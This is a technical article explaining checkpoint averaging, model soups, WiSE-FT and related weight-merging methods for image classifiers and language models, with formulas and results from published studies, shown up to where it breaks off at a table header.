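# Checkpoint averaging and model soups in the training of frontier language models

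## What it means to average the weights of a model

Weight averaging combines several neural networks into one. The networks must share an architecture, so that every number inside one has a counterpart in each of the others. The developer takes the mean of each set of counterparts, which produces a network that is the same size as each of the originals and takes no more compute to run. Meta, Google DeepMind, Cohere and NVIDIA have all described using this kind of averaging to make their language models.

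Averaging the weights of several neural networks often produces a working model, and sometimes one that is better than any of the originals. This isn't obvious, since nobody would expect the byte-by-byte average of two computer programs to run. The result depends heavily on where the original models came from.

A language model takes in text and, through a long series of multiplications and additions, computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses in these calculations. They start out random. A program feeds the model a small batch of text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that followed. The program then works out which way to nudge each weight to reduce the loss, and nudges it. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge. Since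 every batch is a random sample, each nudge suits that batch better than it suits text in general, so the weights fluctuate as the loss falls. From time to time the program saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, so that training can resume after a crash. Checkpoints are also the easiest source of weights to average, because they already exist.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of how training proceeds because the institute released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then another 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents.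 These stages produce the base model, which continues a text fluently but has had little practice at answering requests. Developers usually shrink the learning rate towards the end of a run, which is called learning-rate decay or annealing. Large steps make fast progress but keep overshooting, so smaller steps near the end let the weights settle.

At this stage, a developer can already average the last several checkpoints of the run, or repeat the last part of the run and average the final checkpoints. The Olmo 3 team ran midtraining for the 32-billion-weight model twice in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each time, and merged the results before choosing a final checkpoint. The long-document stage was a single run but also included merges, presumably of that run's own checkpoints.

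The base model then goes through post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on examples of good responses. In preference training, it learns from pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. Some methods, including the one the Olmo team used, train the language model directly on these pairs. Other developers first use the preferences to train a separate reward model that scores responses. In reinforcement learning, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses and receives a score for each, either from a reward model or from a mechanical check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

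At each of these stages, a developer can train several SFT models, reward models or policies and average them. Developers tend to have these versions already. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, ran each post-training stage multiple times while they tried out learning rates and other hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before a run. After such a sweep, developers usually keep the best model and discard the rest.

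### Three operations and their formulas

Averaging methods use much the same arithmetic but differ in how the models being averaged are related. Checkpoint averaging combines snapshots from one training run. A model soup combines the final weights of separate runs that began from the same model, such as ten tuning runs of one base model, each with a different learning rate. A developer can also take a weighted average of a tuned model and the model it started from, which moves the tuned weights part of the way back towards their original values.

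Write w₁ to wₖ for the ingredients, each symbol standing for a complete list of weights. The uniform average is

A = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) / k

A weighted average gives every ingredient its own share:

A = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₖwₖ

where no share is negative and the shares sum to 1. The uniform average is the case in which every share is 1/k.

During a run it is often handier to keep a running average that leans towards the recent past. This is the exponential moving average (EMA). At step t the program updates it by

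mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·wₜ

with β a fixed number between 0 and 1. Applying the rule over and over gives the weights from j steps ago a share of (1 − β)βʲ. With β = 0.9 the newest weights count for 10% of the average and those from ten steps earlier for about 3.5%. The program needs to hold only one extra copy of the weights, whereas a uniform average over a rolling window of the latest checkpoints has to keep every checkpoint in the window. In results the two are close. Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025), in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, tried both on seven of the eight training tasks in a benchmark called AlgoPerf, translation and medical imaging among them. They estimated that reaching the target scores took 636 hours of GPU time without averaging, 548 with the rolling window and 540 with the EMA. Neither kind of average fed back into the training in these experiments; it sat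 beside the run as a better copy of the current model.

Moving a tuned model back towards its start has a formula with only two ingredients, the starting weights w₀ and the tuned weights w₁:

A = (1 − α)·w₀ + α·w₁

This can also be written as w₀ + α(w₁ − w₀). The difference w₁ − w₀, which is everything that tuning changed, is called the task vector, and α is the fraction of it that the developer keeps. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed this method for image classifiers, which tend to gain accuracy on the kind of picture they are tuned on and lose it on other kinds. They recommend α = 0.5 unless there is a particular reason to choose another value. Language models can also lose abilities when they are tuned. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, cites a language model that lost some of its ability to follow instructions when its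 developers tuned it on recordings of animal sounds, and regained it when they merged it with the model it came from.

All of these formulas combine weights along straight lines. Spherical interpolation, which comes up later in the discussion of averaged policies, blends them along an arc.

### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is w²/2. The graph of the loss is a single valley with its lowest point at w = 0. Three noisy training runs descend into it and stop at 0.6, −0.4 and 0.3. Their losses are 0.18, 0.08 and 0.045, with a mean of about 0.102. The average of the three weights is about 0.167, and the loss there is about 0.014, which is about a seventh of the mean loss and a third of the best run's loss.

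For this loss, the mean loss minus the loss of the average equals half the variance of the three weights, here about 0.088. Averaging reduces the error caused by scatter among the runs, but not the error they all share. If the middle run had stopped at 0.4 instead of −0.4, the mean loss would still be 0.102, but the average would be about 0.433, with a loss of 0.094. That is only slightly below the mean loss and well above the loss of the best run.

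Now let the loss be (w² − 1)². Its graph has two valleys, with bottoms at w = 1 and w = −1, where the loss is zero. If one run ends at 1 and another at −1, their average is 0, the top of the ridge between the valleys, where the loss is 1. Averaging can help when both runs end in the same valley. For example, endpoints of 0.9 and 1.1 have losses of about 0.036 and 0.044, and their average is 1, where the loss is zero.

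Real networks have an enormous number of valleys like these two, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its behaviour. For example, a tiny network might have two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by a weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not. One unit has the weight 1, and the network adds its output; the other has the weight −1, and the network subtracts its output. This network returns its input unchanged, whether that is 3 or −3. Swapping the two units preserves this behaviour, but the weights into the units change from (1, −1) to (−1, 1), and so do the weights out of them. Averaging the two versions makes every weight zero, so the averaged network returns 0 for any input.

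Ten hidden units in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 equivalent orders, and real layers have thousands of units. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give this as the reason that averaging two networks trained from separate random starts typically produces a network that works badly. Each training run ends up with an arbitrary ordering, so the average combines units with unrelated functions.

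### Linear mode connectivity and the shared start

When no ridge separates two trained models, so that the models on the straight line between them perform about as well as those two, the pair has linear mode connectivity. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made this into a test. They took one network, trained two copies of it on the same images in different random orders, and then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the results. The height of the barrier is the highest error on that line minus the mean error of the two ends, and they counted anything under 2 percentage points as no barrier. (Song and Zheng measure in loss and subtract the worse of the two ends instead. On either definition, applied to the loss, the ridge in the one-weight example has a height of 1.)

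Sharing only the random starting weights was enough for a small digit recogniser but not for any other network. In the others, the error rose to the level of random guessing partway along the line between the copies. Sharing the early part of training helped. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, copied it, and then trained the copies separately. The barrier between the copies vanished once they shared the first 3% of training for a small image classifier, and the first 20% for ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs.

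Pre-training takes a model far beyond an early phase of training, so one would expect no barrier between two models tuned from the same pre-trained weights. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found this to be true of image classifiers tuned on new material, including clip art and chest X-rays. They did find clear barriers between models trained from random weights, again even when both started from the same ones. The tuned models were also much closer together. On clip art, the distance between two of them (the square root of the summed squared differences of their weights) was 178, against 822 for the pair trained from scratch.

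Distance matters because it limits the damage. Song and Zheng give a standard bound: the loss of the midpoint exceeds the mean loss of the two models by at most

(L / 8) × (distance between the models)²

where L is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change. Models that are 4.6 times closer, as on clip art, have a worst case about 21 times smaller for the same L. The bound only caps the harm, and it promises no gain. Still, it explains why checkpoints from late in one run are the safest ingredients of all, since they have nearly their whole history in common and have had little time to drift apart.

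Models that share a pre-trained start are likely to end up in a common valley, but this isn't guaranteed. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) compared text classifiers tuned from the same copy of BERT, an early language model. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the last layer, yet some pairs of models had large barriers between them. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the models fell into two groups, well connected within each group but poorly connected across groups. One group relied mostly on which words the sentences shared, while the other was more sensitive to grammar. Earlier evidence for a single valley had come almost entirely from image classifiers, and these results limit how far it applies to text.

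### Where the practice came from

The idea is older than deep learning. David Ruppert in 1988 and Boris Polyak in 1990 each proposed averaging the successive points that a noisy optimisation procedure visits, a method now called Polyak–Ruppert averaging. Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved in 1992 that on convex problems, which have a single valley like that of w²/2, the average approaches the bottom as fast as any method of this family can. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the proof does not cover it. Some researchers averaged the weights of neural networks anyway, without drawing much attention to it. Ajroldi and colleagues' examples include the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

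Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the practice with stochastic weight averaging, which they introduced in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. They trained an image classifier conventionally for about three quarters of the usual time, then held the learning rate at a fairly high constant value (or cycled it up and down) so that the weights kept moving around the valley, and took a uniform average of the weights from the end of each pass through the data. In one experiment they instead held the learning rate constant from the very beginning and averaged the later part of the run. The individual models in the average classified about 65% of the test images correctly, and their average classified 81.7% correctly. As in the one-weight example, the models were scattered around the walls of a valley and their mean lay near the floor. Conventional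 training achieves most of the gain seen in this experiment by decaying the learning rate, a link that matters a good deal in pre-training. With the same training time, their usual averaging recipe reached 81.5%, against 80.8% for a conventionally trained network.

### What an ensemble costs

An older way to get the benefit of several models is the ensemble, which keeps them all and averages their predictions. Because it doesn't mix their weights, the models don't have to lie in the same valley of the loss. But an ensemble of k models needs k times the memory and k times the computation of a single model for every answer. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at the common precision of two bytes per weight, so an ensemble of five takes up 320 gigabytes and runs five models for each token, while a single model made by averaging their weights takes up 64 gigabytes. Training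 takes the same computation either way, as *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) points out. That paper extended weight averaging from single runs to whole sweeps of fine-tuned models.

How much of the ensemble's benefit survives in the average? Izmailov and colleagues give an argument for models that lie close together. Let f(w) be a prediction, for instance the probability of one particular answer, and let Δᵢ be the difference between model i and the average A. For small differences,

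f(wᵢ) ≈ f(A) + (slope of f at A) · Δᵢ

with an error on the order of Δᵢ². Take the mean of this over all the models. The left side becomes the ensemble's prediction. On the right the slope terms cancel, because differences from an average always sum to zero, and f(A) is left, the prediction of the averaged model. The two therefore differ only by something on the order of Δ², while any two of the individual models differ by something on the order of Δ. In a check on an image classifier, successive models from one run gave the same label to at most 87.3% of the test images. The averaged model and the ensemble agreed on 95.3%.

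That argument depends on Δ being small, which it is not for the two-unit network and its swapped twin. Their ensemble still copies its input, but the network with their averaged weights returns zero.

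## The original model soups and robustness to unfamiliar data

The models from a tuning sweep differ from one another more than checkpoints from the end of a single run do, because each is trained separately from the same pre-trained weights. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the weights of these models into a soup could still produce a better model than the best one in the sweep. They worked mainly with image classifiers, which are easy to score because the model picks one label from a fixed list and is either right or wrong.

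Most of their runs started from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the caption that fits it best, such as "a photo of a lemon", so it can sort pictures into categories without tuning. Tuning on ImageNet makes it much more accurate on ImageNet photographs, but often less accurate on pictures that look different. To measure that loss, the researchers used five other test sets with categories taken from ImageNet. One is a new collection that imitates the original test set. The others contain artworks and other renditions, sketches, household objects in varied scenes, and photographs that an older classifier had got wrong. Tuning used none of these pictures, so accuracy on them measures a model's robustness to distribution shift.

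### Uniform and greedy soups

The uniform soup averages the weights of every model in the sweep. It requires no further data and no decisions about which models to include, but bad models count as much as good ones, and a single model from a different loss basin can make the soup perform poorly.

The greedy soup adds models one at a time and tests each addition:

1. Set some training pictures aside before tuning (about 2% of them, for ImageNet). Measure every tuned model's accuracy on them and sort the models from best to worst.
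2. Start the soup with the best model.
3. Average in the next model on the list. If the soup has n ingredients and weights A, adding a model with weights w gives (nA + w) / (n + 1).
4. Keep the new ingredient if the soup is at least as accurate on the held-out pictures as it was before. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Continue to the end of the list.

The procedure leaves out any model that would lower the soup's accuracy on the held-out pictures. Since the soup starts from the best model, it can't do worse than that model on those pictures, but this isn't guaranteed for other pictures. The procedure also never retries a model it has left out, even if that model would have combined well with a later one.

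For the main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of CLIP, with 88 million weights, 72 times. They chose the settings for each run at random, and the learning rates differed by up to a factor of 100. The greedy soup kept five of the 72 models.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on the five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
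| Greedily chosen ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |
| Ensemble of all the models | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |

On ImageNet, the greedy soup scored 0.65 points higher than the best single model, and the uniform soup scored 0.4 points lower. On shifted images, both soups beat that model, the greedy soup by about three points and the uniform soup by about three and a half. The two best single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points on shifted images, so choosing a model by its ImageNet accuracy leaves its robustness largely to chance.

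The uniform soup fell short on ImageNet because the models were tuned with a wide range of settings. When the researchers tuned ALIGN, a similar model from Google, 12 times with a narrower range, all the models were accurate and even the uniform soup beat the best of them. Barriers appeared mainly between models tuned at high learning rates. Those models also tended to be inaccurate individually, so the greedy procedure dropped them.

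They then tried the method on ViT-G, a much larger classifier that was already close to the record on ImageNet. The greedy soup kept 14 of 58 tuned models and reached 90.94%, against 90.72% for the single model with the best held-out accuracy and 90.88% for the previous record holder. On shifted images it scored 85.02%, against 84.38% for that single model. The margin over the old record is tiny, but the improvement over the best single model was statistically significant on every test set except the one with household objects. Each model in the soup was already an exponential moving average from its own run, so averaging across runs brought a gain beyond that from averaging within a run. The sweep also included a few models trained with an unusual optimiser setting, and adding any of them to the soup sharply lowered its held-out accuracy. The greedy procedure left them out, but a uniform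 soup would have included them.

### When a soup should beat an ensemble

Izmailov and colleagues' argument established that the predictions of an averaged model and an ensemble are close when the ingredients are close. It doesn't say which of the two is better. Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation that does, for two models with weights w₀ and w₁. The soup has weights (1 − α)w₀ + αw₁. The ensemble mixes the two models' scores in the same proportions, where a score is the raw number a classifier gives each label before converting the numbers to probabilities. The difference between their losses is then roughly

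loss of soup − loss of ensemble ≈ (α(1 − α) / 2) × (β²V − C)

A negative result means that the soup is better.

C is the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to α. It measures how sharply the loss curves upwards along the line between the two models. C is positive in a valley, which favours the soup, and negative on top of a ridge, which favours the ensemble.

V measures how much the two models disagree on the labels to which the soup gives high probability. For each picture, it is the variance across labels of the difference between the models' scores, with each label weighted by the soup's probability for it. These variances are then averaged over all pictures. V is never negative, so this term can only favour the ensemble. β scales the scores, and the researchers set it so that the soup's confidence matched its accuracy as closely as possible.

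With only two possible labels, the variance for one picture is p(1 − p)d², where p is the soup's probability for the first label and d is how much the gap between the two labels' scores differs between the models. If d = 2, the variance is 1 when the soup is undecided (p = 0.5) and about 0.04 when it is confident (p = 0.99). A confident soup therefore performs nearly as well as the ensemble, even when its ingredients produce different scores.

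When the scores are linear in the weights, as they are when tuning changes only the last layer of a classifier, mixing the weights gives the same result as mixing the scores, so the difference should be zero. The formula gives zero in this case, because C equals β²V exactly. This also shows that a valley alone isn't enough for the soup to beat the ensemble. The valley's curvature, C, must exceed β²V, the amount that the disagreement between the two models produces by itself, and the excess can only come from the network's scores being nonlinear in its weights.

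The researchers tested the approximation on 21 pairs of models, varying α in steps of 0.1. Once they excluded the highest learning rate, the approximation tracked the true difference closely and usually had the right sign. Models tuned at that rate end up far from their starting weights, where the approximation can't be expected to hold because it assumes that the scores curve only slightly. The formula therefore helps to explain why soups work when models stay closer to their starting weights, but it is a poor guide when it's unclear whether two models can be mixed.

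In practice, ensembles of two randomly chosen models did slightly better than soups on ImageNet and slightly worse on shifted pictures. The table shows the same pattern for larger collections. The soup therefore performs about as well with far less computation, since the full ensemble runs 72 models on every picture. Ensembles also improved calibration, which soups did not, as discussed in a separate section below.

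### WiSE-FT: moving back towards the start

A year before the soups paper, Wortsman and colleagues reported a way to recover robustness with less compute, by moving a tuned model part of the way back towards its starting weights. They called this WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It needs a starting model that can already do the task to some degree, as CLIP can.

They tested it on a larger CLIP model. Before tuning, this model classified 76.6% of the ImageNet test pictures correctly and averaged 73.4% on the five shifted sets. Tuning all of its weights raised ImageNet accuracy to 86.2% but cut the shifted average to 68.6%. The half-way mix, with α = 0.5, scored 86.8% and 76.9%, better than both the original and the tuned model on both measures.

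On six further shifts, which included satellite images, photographs from wildlife cameras and frames of video, the half-way mix gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points over the tuned model and lost at most 0.3 points on the original task. The starting model had been right less than 30% of the time on two of the six, so it can improve the mix even when it is inaccurate by itself. But when the researchers tuned only CLIP's last layer, the half-way mix lowered ImageNet accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%, while raising average accuracy on the shifted data from 72.6% to 75.9%. The best α depends on the model. For another large classifier, the researchers reported results at α = 0.8, which gained 2.2 points on shifted pictures and stayed within 0.2 points of the tuned model on ImageNet.

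When only the last layer is tuned, the mix is exactly an ensemble of the tuned and original models, which partly explains why it keeps the strengths of both. Wortsman and colleagues measured each model's confidence by the gap between its highest and second-highest scores. The tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, and the original was more confident on the shifted sets. When the scores are added, the more confident model's scores tend to determine the label, and that model was usually the more accurate one on each kind of picture. The same explanation may hold when tuning changes every layer, but the mix is then only approximately an ensemble.

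WiSE-FT also makes the choice of settings less risky. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other gave accuracies on shifted data up to 8 points apart, a gap that a developer could not have predicted from the ImageNet results. Mixing in the original weights removed most of the damage from the more aggressive setting. Of the other adjustments tried, only an exponential moving average over the tuning run matched the best results of the mix. Stopping early and penalising the distance from the starting weights did not. This suggests that averaging itself matters more here than which weights are averaged.

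Averaging across runs can be combined with moving the weights back towards their starting point. In the soups paper, Wortsman and colleagues plotted the accuracies WiSE-FT reached from each single model as α varied. The soups lay beyond all of these curves, and applying WiSE-FT to a soup further raised its accuracy on shifted images.

### How many ingredients?

A sweep of 72 runs takes little compute for a small classifier but a great deal for a language model, so it matters how many models are needed to get most of the benefit. Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, tuned the small CLIP model 50 times, changing only the random seed. Single models scored 79.72% on ImageNet and 46.37% on the shifted sets on average. Averaging two models gave 80.24% and 47.76%, averaging five gave 80.47% and 48.53%, and averaging all 50 gave 80.59% and 48.85%. Two models gave more than half of the total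 gain, and five gave about 87% of it.

The one-weight model from the first section predicts nearly this. When models scatter independently around a common centre, the average of N models has 1/N of the variance of a single model, so averaging two removes half of the error due to scatter and averaging five removes 80%. Jang and colleagues also measured the scatter directly, taking the average of all 50 models as the centre. The distance from the centre fell from 13.1 for one model to 9.2 for the average of two and 5.6 for the average of five, close to the expected 1/√N scaling.

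Their method, Model Stock, uses this geometry to get more out of two models. Treat each task vector as a shared part plus a random part of its own, with all of these parts at right angles to one another. Averaging two task vectors keeps the shared part and halves the squared length of the random part. Shrinking the result slightly brings it closer still to the shared part alone, and the best fraction to keep is

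t = 2cos θ / (1 + cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two task vectors. The merged weights are t times the average of the two tuned models plus (1 − t) times the starting model, with a separate t for each layer. If the task vectors point in the same direction, t is 1 and the result is the plain average. At 60 degrees t is 2/3, and at 90 degrees, where the two models have nothing in common except their start, t is 0 and the layer goes back to its original weights. WiSE-FT leaves α to the developer, whereas here the disagreement between two runs sets the amount of retreat.

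Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, asked whether even the second run is necessary. They first applied Model Stock to all 2,415 possible pairs from 70 of the original CLIP models. A substantial fraction of the merged models were worse than the better of their two ingredients on both measures, and most of the successes came from pairs whose task vectors were well aligned. In the soups paper, by contrast, averaging helped more as the angle between the task vectors approached 90 degrees. That paper compared the merged model with the mean accuracy of its two ingredients, which is easier to beat than the accuracy of the better one, and it left out the highest learning rates. Both results make sense if moderate differences between models give averaging something to cancel, while large differences suggest that at least one run went wrong.

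Their own method, MonoSoup, works on the task vector of a single tuned model. The change to each layer is a matrix of numbers, which a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. MonoSoup divides these patterns into a strong group and a weak group and rescales the groups separately:

new change = (1 − λ) × strong part + λ × weak part

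λ = ρ + (1 − ρ)·c

c² is the weak group's share of the total squared strength, and ρ is the squared ratio of the strongest pattern's strength in the weak group to that of the strongest pattern overall. λ is larger when tuning has spread its changes more evenly across patterns. The method has two versions, neither of which uses any data. One puts the dividing line where the strong group reaches 80% of the total squared strength, and the other computes it from how evenly the strengths are spread.

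Discarding the weak patterns, though simpler, lowered accuracy on ImageNet for both ordinary and shifted pictures, even when the strong group held 95% of the squared strength. Earlier studies had found that it did little harm on small classification tasks.

The two multipliers always add up to 1, so MonoSoup shrinks the tuning change as well as reshaping it. With the 80% dividing line, c is at most about 0.45. If ρ is small and c is near that limit, the strong part keeps about 55% of its size and the weak part about 45%, which is not far from WiSE-FT's half-way mix. (The multipliers can be further apart: on a different kind of image classifier the mean gap between them was about 0.35.) WiSE-FT is therefore the comparison to watch. The fairest test used two publicly available CLIP models that nobody had picked for being unusually good or bad. These are the results for one of them, along with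 methods that need more runs:

| Method | Tuned models needed | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, unchanged | 1 | 78.1 | 46.7 |
| LiNeS | 1 | 78.7 | 52.2 |
| WiSE-FT | 1 | 78.8 | 52.5 |
| MonoSoup | 1 | 78.9 | 53.1 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 79.8 | 50.9 |
| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.7 | 52.0 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.4 | 50.8 |

LiNeS, another single-model method, scales the change from fine-tuning according to layer depth. All three single-model methods gained more than five points on shifted images and did better there than either soup. MonoSoup did best, 0.6 points ahead of WiSE-FT. On ImageNet itself the order was reversed, with the greedy soup 1.5 points ahead of MonoSoup. In these experiments, moving one run's weights back towards their starting values therefore gave most of the robustness, while using several runs added accuracy on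 the original task.

The paper's title claims somewhat more than this. Its comparison with the original soups looks strongest for the run with the highest shifted accuracy out of 70. MonoSoup raised that run's shifted accuracy from 50.67% to 51.60%, above the greedy soup's 50.7%. But finding that run requires training all 70 and testing them on shifted pictures, and its ImageNet accuracy after the edit was 78.3%, compared with 81.0% for the greedy soup. A developer without shifted test pictures would choose the run with the best ImageNet accuracy. After MonoSoup's edit, that run scored 80.0% on ImageNet and 49.95% on the shifted pictures, both below the greedy soup.

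For a large model, the saving in compute could still be reason enough to edit one model instead of making a soup. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues edited a language model with 14 billion weights in 83 seconds on one GPU, and estimated that training ten models for a soup would take 240 GPU-hours. There is no such saving for a developer who has to train those models anyway to find good settings.

### From pictures to text

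The first evidence on language was weaker than the evidence on images. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of the early language models BERT and T5 on four tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, with 32 runs for each combination of model and task. The greedy soup beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations and tied with it in the rest. The largest gain was 2.1 points on a test of 277 sentence pairs, or about six pairs. The researchers also don't describe a separate set of examples for choosing which models to average. If they chose the models using the same examples they used to report scores, the greedy soup could not have scored below the best single model.

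The uniform soup never scored highest, and sometimes it did very badly. On the grammar task, the best large T5 model had a correlation of 61.7 (out of 100) with the right answers, while the uniform soup's was zero. The researchers suggest that the wide range of training settings caused this, as the highest learning rate was a thousand times the lowest. But Juneja and colleagues found barriers even between BERT models trained with the same settings. There is more reason with text models to test each one before adding it to the soup.

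Distribution shift is also harder to define for a language model. A sketch of a lemon and a photograph of one have the same correct label, and CLIP's tuning data clearly contained few sketches. A language model's pre-training data contains some of almost everything, so it's rarely clear what counts as unfamiliar. Reward models, which give a response a single score, are closer to classifiers in this respect, and Google DeepMind's tests of averaged reward models are covered later. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues faced this problem when they tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, on mathematics and science questions. They treated harder or altered versions of the same school mathematics problems as shifted data, and acknowledged that the division was looser than it is for pictures. MonoSoup raised the tuned models' scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points on two such tests. They also report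 a gain of 9.2 points, but that is relative to the base model, and ordinary tuning accounts for most of it.

A better test changed the language of the problems. Tuning the same model only on English mathematics lowered its average score across eight languages from 32.6% to 30.6%, and MonoSoup raised it to 33.8%. Scores improved in seven of the eight languages, though the researchers sampled the model's answers randomly and used only one seed. This resembles the CLIP result, in which tuning damaged abilities outside its own data and moving the weights partway back restored them. The researchers didn't try WiSE-FT or an ordinary soup in either set of language tests, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from MonoSoup's two multipliers and how much from simply moving the weights partway back.

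## Averaging checkpoints along one pre-training run: the ByteDance and Ant Group studies

A model soup averages several trained models, and few developers can afford to pre-train a large language model several times to make one. But a single pre-training run produces many checkpoints, and two Chinese companies published studies in 2025 on the benefits of averaging them. At ByteDance, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in models of many sizes in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*. At Ant Group, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced learning-rate decay entirely with checkpoint averaging in *WSM*.

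Both teams started from a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises during a short warmup, stays constant for most of the run, and then falls to a small value. During the constant phase, the steps are large and the checkpoints are noisy, so a benchmark score can drop from one checkpoint to the next even as the model improves. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes such swings in both overall benchmark scores and answers to individual questions.

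### Gains at a constant learning rate

Li and colleagues trained ordinary "dense" models with 411 million to 70 billion weights, and also mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks called experts. A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes. One that uses 10 billion of its 100 billion weights for any given token is a 10B/100B model, and the largest in the study was 20B/200B. These are some of the gains from averaging checkpoints in the constant phase:

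| Model | Benchmark | Before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B/13B | HumanEval (writing short programs) | 31.1 | 36.6 |
| 10B/100B | HumanEval | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B dense | HumanEval | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| 70B dense | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.9 | 91.3 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so 7.3 points is about 12 problems. The gains did appear across benchmarks and model sizes, but the larger models gained less on some tests where they already did well.

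The team compared three ways of weighting the checkpoints on the 1.3B/13B model: a uniform average, an EMA, and weights that increase linearly from the oldest checkpoint to the newest. After 204 billion tokens, all three beat the unaveraged model, and the linearly increasing weights did best. Later in the run the differences faded, and the team used the uniform average for most of its other experiments.

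Why would recent checkpoints deserve more weight early on? Tian and colleagues borrow an analogy from earlier work, in which a constant-rate run is like travelling down a canyon. Large steps bounce the model from wall to wall while it makes steady progress along the floor. Averaging cancels the bouncing, but it also moves the model back upstream, because the older checkpoints had not come as far. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining*, call this cost lag. A uniform average of N checkpoints spaced V tokens apart has a mean age of

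(N − 1) × V / 2

tokens. Early in a run, when the weights are still changing fast, that can be too old.

ByteDance's tests of spacing fit this account. Ten checkpoints spaced 16 billion tokens apart have a mean age of 72 billion tokens, over a third of a run that has reached 204 billion. At that point, averaging them was worse than not averaging, as was averaging checkpoints 32 billion tokens apart, of which only six existed. The choice of spacing mattered less later in training. The best spacing also grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for a 0.7B/7B model to 8 billion for 1.3B/13B and about 80 billion for 10B/100B. Li and colleagues connect this to the larger batches that developers use for larger models, which mean fewer updates for the same number of tokens.

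They also varied the number of checkpoints, keeping the spacing at 8 billion tokens. Early in the run, adding more checkpoints made the averaged model worse. By the end, 15 checkpoints beat three by nearly a point, and the team settled on ten as a compromise. But at a fixed spacing, more checkpoints also cover a longer stretch of training, so this test doesn't show which of the two produced the gain.

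To explain the gains, Li and colleagues extend the valley algebra from the first section to many weights and conclude that averaging works best when the checkpoints' errors point in opposing directions. But that algebra only compares the averaged model's loss with the mean loss of the individual checkpoints. The averaged model must also beat the latest checkpoint, which is harder because that checkpoint has usually made more progress than the others in the window.

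The team then averaged checkpoints from the decay phase. Early in the decay, the average was already about as good as the fully decayed model, and for some larger models it was better. The gain shrank as the learning rate fell, because the checkpoints were by then close together. To test whether averaging could replace the decay, the researchers continued training a 1.3B/13B model from 1.4 trillion tokens in two runs of 250 billion tokens each, one with a constant learning rate and one with a decaying rate. At first the average of the constant-rate checkpoints was much better than the model from either run. By the end it was about as good as the decayed model.

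### Averaging as a decay applied afterwards

The similarity has an algebraic explanation, which Tian and colleagues developed into a method. Take four successive checkpoints, w₁ to w₄, and write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the updates between them:

w₂ = w₁ + u₁

w₃ = w₁ + u₁ + u₂

w₄ = w₁ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃

Three of the four checkpoints contain u₁, two contain u₂, and only the last contains u₃. The uniform average is therefore

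(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) / 4 = w₁ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

This equals the first checkpoint plus the next three updates, each scaled down more than the one before. A linearly decaying learning rate would shrink the updates in the same way, so averaging acts as a learning rate decay that the developer applies after training.

The same reasoning works for unequal shares. If the checkpoints have shares a₁ to aₖ, update i keeps a fraction sᵢ of its size, where

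sᵢ = aᵢ₊₁ + aᵢ₊₂ + … + aₖ

Subtracting neighbouring fractions gives the shares back:

aᵢ = sᵢ₋₁ − sᵢ, with s₀ = 1 and sₖ = 0

A developer can therefore start from any decay curve that never rises and stays between 1 and 0, read off the fractions, and compute the shares that reproduce it. For four checkpoints, some common choices work out as follows:

| Type of average | Shares, oldest to newest | Fractions of the three updates |
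|---|---|---|
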